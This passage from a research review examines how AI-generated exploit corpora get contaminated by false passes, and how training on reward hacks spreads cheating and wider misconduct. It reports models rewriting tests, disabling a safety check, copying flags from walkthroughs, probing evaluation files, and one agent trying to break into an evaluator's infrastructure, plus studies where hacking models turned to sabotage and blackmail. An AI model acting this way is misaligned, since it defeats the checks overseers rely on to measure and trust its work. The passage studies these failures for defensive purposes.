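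Vulnerable methods usually do ordinary work as well. A library's unpacking method, for example, runs whenever someone opens a harmless archive, so a program that unpacked one and then printed the success marker would be post-hoc valid. A program that calls the vulnerable method can pass the check even if it only uses the method benignly or validates its exploit unreliably. Gezgin and colleagues inspected only the programs that failed the post-hoc check, so their analysis would not have caught such cases among the 65.

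The check can also reject a real exploit. Developers sometimes fix a flaw at a different place from where it does its damage, and an exploit that never executes the patched method would then fail. This error is probably rarer, because most exploits pass through the code that the patch changed. Comparing the exploit's results on the vulnerable and patched versions, much as CyberForge compares altered and original projects, would test whether those results depend on the flaw.

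Repair tasks have a similar weakness, since success is often judged by whether an error no longer appears. In late 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its own evaluation logs for cheating. It found that OpenAI's o4-mini had passed 5 of 498 bug-fixing tasks with changes that satisfied the tests but would clearly not work as repairs. In one case, the bug was causing a safety check inside the program to fail, and the model disabled the check.

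### Real effects from the wrong cause

A better verifier checks the target directly. In CVE-Bench, a benchmark of known vulnerabilities in server software, the agent has to use a particular vulnerability to cause a particular effect, such as creating a file on the server or making the server stop responding. The scoring system keeps checking the server for that effect, so an agent can't pass by printing a message.

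A false exploit can still pass an execution check by producing the expected effect without using the vulnerability. On one task in CAISI's internal version of the benchmark, GPT-4o had to craft a request that would send the server into an endless loop. Instead, it sent so much data that the server stopped responding. The scoring system correctly detected an unresponsive server, but the vulnerability hadn't caused the failure.

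Claude Opus 4, o3, o4-mini and o1 also found ways around the intended vulnerability on some of the 15 tasks. Several models found loopholes in the same few tasks, as you would expect if the loopholes were built into the tasks. A newer version of CVE-Bench closes several of them.

An unresponsive server is weak evidence because many things can cause it. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, May 2026) requires an effect that is much harder to produce by accident. The benchmark has 898 tasks based on real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, Google's V8 JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. The agent gets the vulnerable software, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It must turn that input into unauthorised code execution, which means running code with privileges it should not have. Each target holds a freshly generated flag that only code with those privileges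 can read.

Capturing such a flag is good evidence that a real attack took place, but it doesn't show which vulnerability the attack exploited. Wang and colleagues therefore count a run as a success only if a judge also finds that it used the intended vulnerability. The judge's verdicts agreed closely with human experts' verdicts on a sample. The main results come from one two-hour attempt per task with standard defences switched off.

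| Model | Flags captured | Through the intended vulnerability | By another path | Contamination rate if the flag were the only check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69 | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 90 | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 11 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 21 | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 6 | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 7 | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 22% |
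| All | 575 | 369 | 206 | 36% |

A stronger teacher can produce more errors of this kind, because finding an unintended exploit takes skill. GPT-5.5 exploited the intended vulnerability about twice as often as GPT-5.4, but took another path eight times as often. On short programming tasks, by contrast, weaker models produced more false passes because they made more mistakes.

Wang and colleagues read some of the trajectories and describe two ways agents ended up targeting a different flaw from the intended one. Most often, the agent was studying the intended flaw, noticed a more useful one nearby and switched to it. More rarely, it decided that the intended flaw was not exploitable and searched the software for a new one, by reading source code or, in a few cases, by feeding the program many generated inputs.

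In some of these rarer cases, the agent may have been right about the intended flaw. The benchmark doesn't have a reference exploit for every task, and its creators accept that some vulnerabilities may be impossible to exploit. On any task where that is true, *g* is zero, so every captured flag is a false example no matter how many attempts the builder makes.

### Whether an unintended exploit is a failure

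Wang and colleagues call the gap between flags and successes an important capability signal. An agent that finds and exploits an unlisted flaw has done something at least as impressive as the assigned task. But the researchers leave these runs out of their main score because real software often has several flaws, some easier to exploit than the intended one, and an agent may already know about old ones. Counting only the intended flaw makes the comparison between agents fairer and helps defenders who want to know how serious a particular flaw is.

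CAISI's *AI models can cheat on evaluations* focuses on whether a solution departs from the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the model broke an explicit rule or should have known better, because either way the evaluation may not be measuring what the evaluator thinks it is.

These positions are compatible, since one concerns what the agent can do and the other what the test measured. In a training corpus, whether an unintended run is spurious depends on its label. All 206 unintended runs in the table are spurious if each example is labelled "exploit of vulnerability X", but nearly all are correct if the label is only "achieved unauthorised code execution". The run in which GPT-4o overwhelmed the server would be doubtful even under a loose label, because it relied on volume and arguably didn't use a flaw.

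Most corpora of real vulnerabilities name the vulnerability, and a wrong name causes practical problems. A student model that trains on a description of one flaw followed by an exploit of another learns a connection that doesn't exist. A developer who uses the exploit to test a patch may find that it still works and wrongly conclude that the patch failed. And when the agent gave up on the intended flaw, the trajectory contains an argument that the flaw can't be exploited, while the label implies that the agent exploited it.

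### Answers that the agent looked up

A working flag comparison can still accept an agent that copied the flag. Cybench, one of the benchmarks Zhuo and colleagues used to test their models, consists of 40 challenges from past competitions, and contestants have published solutions to many of them. CAISI found four cases in which a model solved a challenge by finding a walkthrough or the flag online, three involving GPT-5 and one involving o3. Agents also found a flag in a configuration file that was accessible by mistake.

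Guessing was much more common and never worked. Every model in CAISI's comparison tried to guess a flag on at least one task, and some did so in most of their attempts.

Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, studied copying more systematically. They gave 22 models web search and ran each once on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench challenges, under three versions of the instructions. They reviewed every run for searches aimed at the specific challenge or competition, and for attempts to read the flag or other evaluation files from the agent's own environment. They didn't count research into general techniques as cheating.

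| Instruction about cheating | Passes | Without cheating | With cheating | Share with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 210 | 132 | 78 | 37.1% |
| Solve the challenge legitimately | 204 | 174 | 30 | 14.7% |
| List of prohibited actions, with automatic failure | 185 | 174 | 11 | 5.9% |

(The middle row covers 21 models, because one model's run was invalid.)

With no instruction, 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. The exception, DeepSeek-R1-0528, didn't pass a single task. Two earlier audits of Cybench that Kouremetis and colleagues cite found far less cheating, in about 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs. Part of the difference is real, since the agents had convenient search tools and no instruction to avoid using them, and part comes from a broader definition of cheating. The 3.4% audit looked for successful runs that had used a public solution or overwritten the tests,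 while Kouremetis and colleagues flag any search clearly aimed at finding a solution, even if it found nothing.

The 37.1% is therefore probably an upper limit on the share of passes in which the agent copied the answer. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks with no instruction, 11 of them with cheating. When the instructions asked for a legitimate solution, it passed 20 and cheated on none of them. It could apparently solve most of these tasks without cheating, so in some of the 11 runs it may have looked for a shortcut and then carried out a real attack. Overall, runs with cheating passed 47% of the time and runs without it 39%, which suggests that looking for a shortcut often failed to produce a pass.

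If an agent looks for a walkthrough, finds nothing useful and then carries out the attack, the exploit is real and its label is correct. But fine-tuning still trains the student on the whole trajectory, including the search for a walkthrough.

Most usefully for a builder, the instructions didn't reduce the supply of good data. Clean passes rose from 132 to 174 under either instruction. Some cheating remained, but its form changed. Web searches appeared in 161 of the 167 runs with cheating when there was no instruction, but in only 25 runs under the strictest one. Runs that probed the environment for the flag rose from 15 to 20, and seven models did this only after the threat of automatic failure. Each combination of model, task and instruction ran only once, so these small numbers could be partly due to chance.

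The risk is greatest for corpora based on old competitions, because the solutions are public. Zhuo and colleagues collected 8,361 writeups from a single website for CTF-Dojo and matched 252 of them to its challenges. An agent with internet access could find the same pages.

### Trajectories produced with hints

Builders sometimes deliberately give the teacher part of the answer. Zhuo and colleagues matched writeups to 150 of CTF-Dojo's 658 challenges. They removed the flags, and two of the researchers checked that none remained. They put the cleaned text into the teacher's prompt, with instructions to use it as inspiration without referring to it. Afterwards they deleted the writeup from each trajectory. They manually checked a random 20% of the trajectories for reasoning that still repeated or paraphrased the hint.

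Hints produced a lot of extra data, raising the average number of solved challenges across the six models compared from 168 to 217. If the whole gain came from challenges with a writeup, hints led to solutions for about a third of those challenges. Of the two teachers, Qwen3-Coder's solve rate rose from 23.9% to 32.5% and DeepSeek-V3-0324's from 30.4% to 33.9%. In binary exploitation, their gains were only 1.2 and 1.5 percentage points. A plausible reason is that a writeup supplies the idea for an attack, but the hard part of binary exploitation is often getting the attack to work.

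These trajectories are not spurious exploits in the sense used here. The agent attacked a real target and got the flag from it, so *E* = 1. The misleading part is the implied account of how the agent found the attack. If *z* is the hint, the kept trajectories follow

*p*(*y* | *x*, *z*, pass) = π(*y* | *x*, *z*) · *V*(*x*, *y*) / *P*(pass | *x*, *z*),

but the stored example contains only *x* and *y*. The student learns to produce, from the task alone, steps that the teacher chose with the solution in front of it.

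What the student learns depends on whether the task contained enough evidence for those steps. Suppose the hint identifies the weak function in a large program, and the agent goes straight to it. If an expert would have noticed something suspicious about that function, the student may learn to notice it too, as the builders want. If nothing in the task pointed there, the student learns to pick a function and proceed as if it had a reason, which amounts to guessing confidently on a new task without a hint. The stored text can look the same in both cases.

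Zhuo and colleagues describe the 20% check as confirming that the final data reflect self-directed problem-solving, but it looks for hint text in the agent's reasoning, and the prompt had told the agent to use the hint without mentioning it. An agent that followed this instruction would pass even if the writeup had determined every important decision. The check is therefore good evidence only that the trajectories don't quote the writeups.

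Cyber-Zero, the team's earlier corpus with a simulated terminal, gives its hints later. When the model playing the contestant repeats a mistake or heads in an unproductive direction, the model that plays the terminal and has the writeup can add a short, marked suggestion to its output. Zhuo and colleagues found that the contestant rarely captured the flag without these hints.

A mid-run hint causes trouble whether or not the builders delete it. If they keep it, the student trains on terminal output that includes advice, which would not appear in a real terminal, and may learn to keep going until advice arrives. If they delete it, the agent abandons a failing approach and adopts the right one for no visible reason. One of the main benefits of training on full trajectories is that they show how an agent recovers from a mistake, but here the most important step came from a model that had read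 the solution.

### How often models try shortcuts

Contamination also depends on how often a teacher tries a shortcut without being asked. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published rates for its own cybersecurity tasks in July 2026. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an action outside the task's scope or against its rules that serves as a shortcut to the goal. Common examples were searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target and probing the evaluation software for the answer.

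The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. More capable models didn't cheat consistently more or less than others, and AISI thinks the details of each model's training matter a good deal.

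These rates count all attempts, including failed ones, and are lower bounds because AISI's automated monitor may have missed some cases. CAISI likewise found that attempts were much more common than successful cheating. Several of the strategies it saw could never have worked, such as editing a local copy of the target's source code when the real target was on another machine.

A modest rate of shortcut attempts can still matter after filtering. For example, a teacher might have CTF-Dojo's overall pass rate of one in eight and try a shortcut in 10% of its runs. If a tenth of those shortcuts produce the flag, 1% of all runs are spurious passes and the contamination rate is about 8%. If half of them do, it is about 40%.

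Broken tasks probably make this worse. A task with no solution in a training pipeline has the same problem as a vulnerability that can't be exploited, since only a false solution can pass. AISI accidentally misconfigured one of its tasks so that it couldn't be solved. The model was so persistent that it ran code on an outside service in a failed attempt to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, setting off a security alert. CTF-Dojo tests its containers automatically, but the test doesn't establish that each challenge is solvable.

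Newer models vary far more. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes a reward-hacking test with 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest of any model, and 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. At the high end, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

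*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly wide range on tasks outside cybersecurity, such as proving theorems, locating photographs and playing chess. Each environment contains a planted opportunity to cheat, and in most, a run counts as cheating if the agent tries to take it.

| Study | What the rate measures | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Cybersecurity runs with attempted cheating | Claude Mythos Preview, 7.8% | GPT-5.4, 14.1% |
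| Kouremetis and colleagues, no instruction | Cybench tasks with attempted cheating | DeepSeek-R1-0528, 0% | Claude Opus 4.8, 65.2% |
| Phan and colleagues | Average over ten categories of task | Claude Opus 5.5, 11.2% | Grok 4.7, 77.9% |
| Gray Swan | Reward hacking in 25 scenarios | GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.8% |

A model's cheating rate can also vary widely between kinds of task. In CheatBench, GPT-6 Astra never cheated on software engineering and always cheated on tedious calculations. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 2% of board games and in all of the office-work tasks. The wording of the prompt also affects cheating. An earlier chess test by another researcher asked agents to beat the best chess algorithms. When Phan and colleagues changed one sentence of the prompt to ask for a demonstration of chess ability against other players, cheating fell sharply. A prompt that asks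 an agent only to get the flag may similarly encourage shortcuts.

Builders often have a limited choice of teacher. Zhuo and colleagues avoided OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for CTF-Dojo because of restrictions on using proprietary models' outputs as training data, and other builders who want to release a corpus face similar ones. That leaves mainly open-weight models, and iAfrica reports that several of these were among the worst in Gray Swan's test. On Cybench, however, Kouremetis and colleagues found the lowest rate of attempts among DeepSeek's open-weight models (17%) and the highest among Anthropic's (44%). Published rankings are therefore a poor substitute for testing a teacher on the builder's own tasks, with the prompt and tools that will produce the corpus.

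## What training on a contaminated corpus does to a model

A model fine-tuned on a contaminated corpus can look honest and show the damage only after further training. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which about one in eighty training examples was a reward hack.

### Countdown-Code

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task simple enough to measure cheating exactly. It uses the Countdown number game, in which the player combines a few given numbers with basic arithmetic, using each exactly once, to reach a target. The model receives one short file with the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and another with the test that checks the answer. It returns edited versions of both, so it can solve the puzzle, change the puzzle or weaken the test.

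This gives every attempt two scores:

- The *proxy reward* is 1 if the returned test accepts the returned answer.
- The *true reward* is 1 if the answer solves the original puzzle.

The proxy and true rewards correspond to *V* and *E* in the earlier notation, so a reward hack has a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The researchers trained on the proxy reward and a small reward for correct formatting, and used the true reward only for measurement.

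The corpus contains the 15,599 attempts that earned a proxy reward of 1, out of about 16,000 collected from OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2% of the corpus, or roughly 190 attempts, were hacks. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, although its prompt stated that only a passing test would earn a reward. When it failed to find a solution, it sometimes rewrote the test. If only one in eight attempts had passed, as in CTF-Dojo, instead of 97%, the same number of hacks per attempt would have made about 9% of the corpus false.

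Khalifa and colleagues first ran reinforcement learning on eight models without fine-tuning them beforehand, and two learned to hack. They then fine-tuned the other six with five passes over the contaminated corpus and ran the same reinforcement learning on new puzzles. After fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning, all six had hacking rates close to zero.

| Model | Hacking after reinforcement learning only | Hacking after contaminated fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
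|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None learned | 80–90% at its peak in training, 96% in the final test |
| Qwen3-8B | None learned | 80–90% at its peak in training |
| Qwen3-4B | None learned | Under 20% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None learned | Under 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | None learned | Little or none |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None learned | Close to zero |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61% in the final test | Not part of this comparison |
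| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Learned to hack | Not part of this comparison |

In the two models that hacked most, the true reward fell as hacking rose, so hacks were replacing correct solutions the models could previously find. A builder who tested either model right after fine-tuning would have seen almost nothing wrong.

### How much of this the contamination caused

The table compares fine-tuned models with models that had no fine-tuning. This comparison is weaker than it looks because five passes over 15,599 puzzles change a model in many ways, some of which could affect later hacking even if every example were honest.

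Of the models tested, only Qwen2.5-7B has a proper control. Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks from its corpus, fine-tuned the model on the rest and ran identical reinforcement learning. Hacking stayed near zero throughout, and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any condition they tried with this model. The model almost always cheated when the corpus included the hacks, so those roughly 190 examples caused the difference.

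In a second experiment, the researchers varied the contamination rate. They built corpora of 2,000 examples each, in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks, and put three small models through both stages. More contamination led to earlier hacking in all three. In Llama-3.2-3B, hacking eventually reached about 80% at every contamination rate. The other two models settled at 19% and 40% with 5% contamination, and at 45–52% with 10% or 20%.

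The share of hacks in the corpus seems to matter more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B hacked about 80% of the time after training on the 5% corpus, which contained only 100 hacks, but less than 20% of the time after training on the original corpus, which contained almost twice as many. The comparison is rough because the original corpus was larger, which also meant many more training steps. Khalifa and colleagues contrast their result with that of Souly and colleagues (2025), who found that a roughly fixed number of bad examples was enough to deliberately poison a model at any dataset size.

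The results from the small corpora also show why a clean control matters. Qwen2.5-3B hacked about 60% of the time after reinforcement learning alone, but 19% of the time if it had first trained on the 5% corpus. For this model, fine-tuning on mostly honest examples apparently did more to discourage hacking than the 100 hacks did to encourage it.

### What the contaminated models learned

The corpus also seems to have influenced which hack the models used. Qwen2.5-7B, which was trained on o4-mini's hacks, almost always weakened the test. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to hack on its own, instead changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach. This is what you would expect if Qwen2.5-7B had copied o4-mini, but the corpus might not account for the whole difference, because the two models also differ in size.

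Some of the behaviour carried over to ordinary programming. Khalifa and colleagues gave three of the trained models HumanEval tasks, with up to three tests visible and the rest hidden. A judge checked for solutions that hard-coded the visible tests' expected answers. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the hard-coded share rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B. For Qwen3-8B, it was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning. Rates were lower on harder LeetCode problems, at 10% to 14%.

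The models had never seen this trick in the corpus, so they had learned something more general than how to rewrite one test. It's hard to know how much more general, because the programming tasks used nearly the same prompt and the same two-file format, and the judge's agreement with human annotators was only moderate to substantial.

### How a rare hack can take over

The training algorithm helps explain how a model can go from almost no hacking to almost constant hacking. Khalifa and colleagues used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), as do most of the reinforcement-learning studies discussed here. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward *r*ᵢ with the rest of the group:

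*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage *A*ᵢ more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt in a group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a puzzle it can't solve. Seven fail honestly, and one passes by rewriting the test. The hack has an advantage of 2.6, and each honest failure has an advantage of −0.4. On an easier puzzle where five honest attempts and one hack pass, each of the six has an advantage of only 0.6. Reinforcement learning therefore reinforces a hack most strongly on puzzles where nothing else works, and these are the puzzles on which o4-mini had tended to cheat. The corpus may have taught the students to try hacks where reinforcement learning would reinforce them most.

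Rejection-sampling fine-tuning weights every kept example equally, so it lacks this extra push. But even a few hacks in the corpus may make it easier for a model to discover the rest if it is later trained by reinforcement learning with a flawed verifier.

### Test suites that accept wrong programs

A second experiment found much less damage from a higher rate of false passes. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* trained models on 250 short Python tasks from MBPP, which has about three original tests per task. These tests miss many mistakes. One arm rewarded programs that passed them, and the other, otherwise identical, rewarded programs that passed a separate set of about 105 tests per task. The study was preregistered, so the main predictions and analyses were fixed before the results existed.

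About 15% of the programs rewarded under the original tests failed the larger test set. In 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one pass, depending on the model, every program that passed the original tests failed the larger set, so all of the positive advantage went to these false passes.

After 400 steps, the two versions of the main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, performed almost equally well on new tasks. The version trained on stricter tests was ahead by 0.2 percentage points (90% interval −0.4 to 0.7), although its training reward had been 8.4 points lower. The weaker tests therefore raised the other version's training reward without measurably worsening its performance on new tasks.

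The share of false passes also did not grow during these runs or during new 800-step runs on two of the three models, although a modest rise could easily have gone undetected in one of the longer runs.

The study's explanation is that training selected mistakes the models were already making and didn't teach them new ones. Three observations support this:

- A check made before training, using 16 sample programs per task, predicted fairly well which tasks would produce false passes during training (a rank correlation of 0.80 in the main model).
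- The untrained models already made the same mistakes. For nine of eleven persistent errors, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' false passes as among the trained models'.
- On the task with the largest persistent error, all 55 of the confirmed wrong programs were different. A model that had settled on one winning trick would presumably have repeated it.

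This explanation was not part of the preregistered analysis, so it deserves less confidence than the main result. The study also examined all 2,821 false passes from the main model and found that only about 48% were wrong programs. In most of the rest, the stricter tests were at fault, for example because they rejected correct code or used inputs that the task didn't allow.

The tasks were short and the models small, but Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) later found something similar with a larger model and harder tasks. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, they trained a 9-billion-parameter model to repair real software projects from the SWE-Gym collection. They counted a passing repair as false only if two language models judged it wrong and a test run exposed a fault that the repair had introduced. By this cautious standard, 26% of distinct passing repairs were false, and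 another 37% were uncertain.

They then added tests that caught about a quarter of the false repairs, and trained the model again. The retrained model passed the new tests only 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points more often than the model trained without them. Scores on two separate benchmarks changed by −0.1 and 1.1 points, well within the variation between runs. But those benchmarks also have weak tests, so they could not have shown whether the model was writing fewer false repairs.

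### Why the two results differ

Countdown-Code and the MBPP experiment seem to give conflicting evidence about whether false passes are dangerous. The main reason is probably that a single hack works on every Countdown puzzle. A model that learns to weaken the test on one puzzle can do the same on the next, so each reward reinforces the same behaviour. A false pass in MBPP is usually an ordinary mistake that the tests for that task miss, and the same mistake on another task would usually not be rewarded.

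The stage at which false examples enter training also matters. The MBPP models had no fixed set of demonstrations to train on, so the only false passes in their training came from their own attempts. The closest comparison in Countdown-Code is the group of eight models that went straight to reinforcement learning, six of which did not learn to hack even though they could rewrite the test throughout. In both experiments, then, reinforcement learning mostly amplified what a model already tended to do. Training on the contaminated corpus changed that tendency, at least in Qwen2.5-7B.

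Differences in model size and test access may also contribute. The models in the MBPP experiment had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, while the two that hacked most after contaminated fine-tuning had 7 and 8 billion. A Countdown model could edit its own test, so a successful hack guaranteed a pass.

Neither experiment quite matches the usual way of building an exploit corpus. Countdown-Code's corpus has the right form, but its teacher has a 97% pass rate and its task takes only one turn. The MBPP study has more realistic errors but doesn't include supervised training on them. Someone could fill the gap by fine-tuning a model on MBPP's false passes, then running the same reinforcement learning.

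### Random errors and errors a model can trigger

*Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, concludes that the effect of these errors on training depends less on how often they occur than on whether the model can learn to cause them.

Random errors mostly slow learning down. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues, reversing the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions lowered a Qwen model's final score only from 75.9% to 72.0%. But a Llama model collapsed when the researchers reversed 30%, and in another experiment, reversing the rewards of 10% of individual attempts lowered scores by 3 to 5 points.

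Errors that a model can trigger are more dangerous. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) showed this with decimal addition and subtraction by giving an otherwise perfect verifier one deliberate flaw, such as accepting any response that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy stalled at about 64%, compared with 86% under a perfect verifier. When the word was "python", accuracy fell below 1%.

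The difference came from what each model wrote with the rewarded word. The model rewarded for "Certainly" usually put the word at the front and worked through the sum as before. The model rewarded for "python" began to write what looked like a computer program, followed by an invented result. Training reinforced the rest of the output along with the word that earned the reward.

Egashira and colleagues capture this with a quantity they call conditional advantage. Let *S*ₜ be the set of outputs that contain trigger *t*, and let *A*\*(*y*) be the advantage that output *y* would have had under a perfect verifier. Then

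*C*(*t*) = average of *A*\*(*y*) over the outputs *y* in *S*ₜ.

A positive value means outputs with the trigger tend to be more accurate than the model's other outputs. In tests of many three-token triggers, the result depended on this value and on how common the trigger was before training.

| | Trigger goes with correct answers | Trigger goes with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Common before training | Accuracy stalls | Accuracy collapses |
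| Rare before training | Trigger spreads and accuracy stalls | Trigger usually fades |

A verifier with a lower error rate can do more harm to the model trained on its output. In one comparison, a verifier accepted answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low. Accepting errors in only one direction halved the range of wrong answers but did more harm, because the model could learn to be consistently wrong in that direction.

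Countdown-Code only partly fits the table. A hack has a true reward of 0 by definition, so its conditional advantage can't be positive, and hacks were rare when reinforcement learning began. Going by the table, they should have faded. They never became common in Llama-3.1-8B, but they came to dominate in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. One possible reason is that the hacks appeared mainly on puzzles where every honest attempt failed. Under a perfect verifier, the whole group would have scored 0, so the hack would have been no worse than the other attempts, with no correct answer to outscore it.

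Verifiers can also err by rejecting correct work. In the arithmetic experiments, this mostly delayed learning. Even when the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese. In software repair, however, Zhang and colleagues found that 55% of the SWE-Gym tasks they judged had a test that rejected correct repairs. When they removed or repaired such tasks, models trained on the resulting set scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on the two benchmarks than models trained on the original tasks. One task asked for a warning message without giving its wording, but the hidden test required the exact sentence from the original project. Only attempts that reproduced that sentence passed, so training favoured recalling the original over solving the problem. A capture-the-flag task with an old published solution could have a similar effect.

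### From reward hacks to other misconduct

Training on reward hacks can lead to more cheating or worse performance on tasks with an automatic check, and it can also affect behaviour where there is no check to exploit. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment when narrow training on one kind of bad behaviour produces other kinds that the model wasn't trained on.

The best-known result on reward hacks comes from Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), in which MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks with exploitable checks. The models that learned to hack later cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged code for safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims. The researchers had told the models about the hacks, either in the prompt or in invented documents added to earlier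 training, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would come to behave this way without being told about them.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect with the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, and the prompt again hinted at ways to pass. By the end of training, the models that had learned to hack did so almost every time. Jose and Stastny then tested the models in a range of scenarios that allowed misbehavior. In one, the model is a trading assistant that could gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules. In another, it could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that monitors it.

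Misconduct rose at about the time each model began to hack, while runs that never learned to hack showed no such rise. Both groups of runs used the same tasks and prompts, so this is good evidence that the hacking caused the rise. But the scenarios were artificial, and another language model did the scoring.

Attempts to reproduce the effect on other open-weight models have had mixed results. Some models that became frequent reward hackers showed almost no other misconduct, even after training on many kinds of hacks.

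The models' instructions seem to matter too. When Jose and Stastny added a line to the training prompt describing hacking as acceptable, the models still learned to hack, but scored about the same on misconduct as models that had never learned to. This suggests that the wider effect comes from learning to do something the model associates with bad behaviour, not just from receiving an undeserved reward. But they note that a replication by Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from such prompts.

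If that explanation is right, a trajectory in which the agent knowingly copies a flag from a walkthrough should be more likely to affect the student's wider behaviour than one in which it honestly attacks the wrong flaw, because only the first looks like cheating. Most errors in the MBPP experiment were honest mistakes, and *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* did not test for wider misconduct.

### Whether supervised training is enough

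The misconduct in these experiments followed reinforcement learning, but many exploit corpora are used only for supervised fine-tuning. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) shows that supervised training can also have wide effects. The researchers fine-tuned models on conversations in which an assistant exploits flaws in how its work is scored, mostly on harmless tasks. The models went on to hack on unfamiliar tasks, and some also became misaligned in other ways. Most of the demonstrations were deliberately chosen hacks, so the dataset, though a useful guide to a corpus of reward hacks, is a poor guide to a corpus of software attacks with a few per cent of contamination.

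EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a related test with 26 kinds of flawed verifier for coding problems. Fine-tuning models on hacks of some verifiers increased their hacking of verifiers absent from the training data. This happened with Qwen models only when the prompt asked them to hack, but with GPT-OSS models it happened even without such a prompt. A builder who checks a Qwen student only with ordinary prompts could therefore miss a hacking ability it learned from the corpus.

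The training data in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) is closer in form to a modern exploit corpus. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on invented trajectories in which agents, for example, shut down another agent's process or used resources without permission. They then tested the model in separate scenarios where it could leak confidential information.

| Fine-tuning data | Rate of leaking |
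|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| Trajectories that were harmless from the start | 15.5% |
| Trajectories with adversarial actions | 24.9% |

Fine-tuning on harmless trajectories also produced more than half of the increase, so comparing a model before and after fine-tuning would have exaggerated the effect of the bad actions. Harmless trajectories from Gemini 2.5 Flash led to slightly more leaking than those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the same tasks, so a student can evidently pick up unwanted behaviour from a teacher even when no individual action looks wrong.

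### What this implies for security exploits

Experiments on the effect of false passes have used arithmetic, number puzzles, short programs and software repair. *Checking the Checkers*, which covers work up to September 2026, reports that nobody had studied verifier errors in training on agentic tasks. Zhang and colleagues have since done so for software repair. The range of models is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies in the synthesis that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

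A non-exhaustive search found no study that varied the contamination rate in a corpus of security exploits. CTF-Dojo and Cyber-Zero both improved their student models' benchmark scores, but neither compared a contaminated corpus with a clean one.

Without direct evidence, the most useful question about a spurious exploit is probably whether the same behaviour would pass on other tasks. Some of the cases described earlier clearly would. A program that prints the success marker without attacking anything can pass any check that relies on the marker, and an agent that searches for a published walkthrough can try this on any old competition challenge. These cases resemble Countdown-Code's hacks, and even a small share of them could matter if the student later goes through reinforcement learning or further rounds of rejection sampling. An agent that exploits a flaw other than the labelled one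 has usually done something specific to that target. This is closer to the MBPP errors, and the more likely harm is the false link between description and attack mentioned earlier.

The near-zero hacking rates after supervised training in Countdown-Code are also not reassuring, because only 1.2% of that corpus was hacks. Measured rates of false passes in security tasks are often far higher, such as 44% in PoC-Gym and 36% in ExploitGym.

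A direct test would fine-tune the same model on several corpora of equal size, built from the same tasks and differing only in their share of spurious exploits. One corpus would need to have none, because genuine attack trajectories might change a model's behaviour by themselves. The researchers would have to judge the fine-tuned models' attacks with a stricter check than the one used to build the corpora. Otherwise, a model that had learned to pass the original check with spurious exploits would appear more skilled.

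## Re-running exploits under stricter checks

Changing the test conditions slightly exposes many false exploits. A flag copied from a website is wrong once the target has a new flag, and a program that attacks its own imitation of a flaw still appears to succeed after developers have fixed the real one. A builder can re-run each example in a finished corpus under stricter checks like these, or use them to improve the verifier before collecting any data.

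### Replay with a new flag

Replay repeats the attack without the agent:

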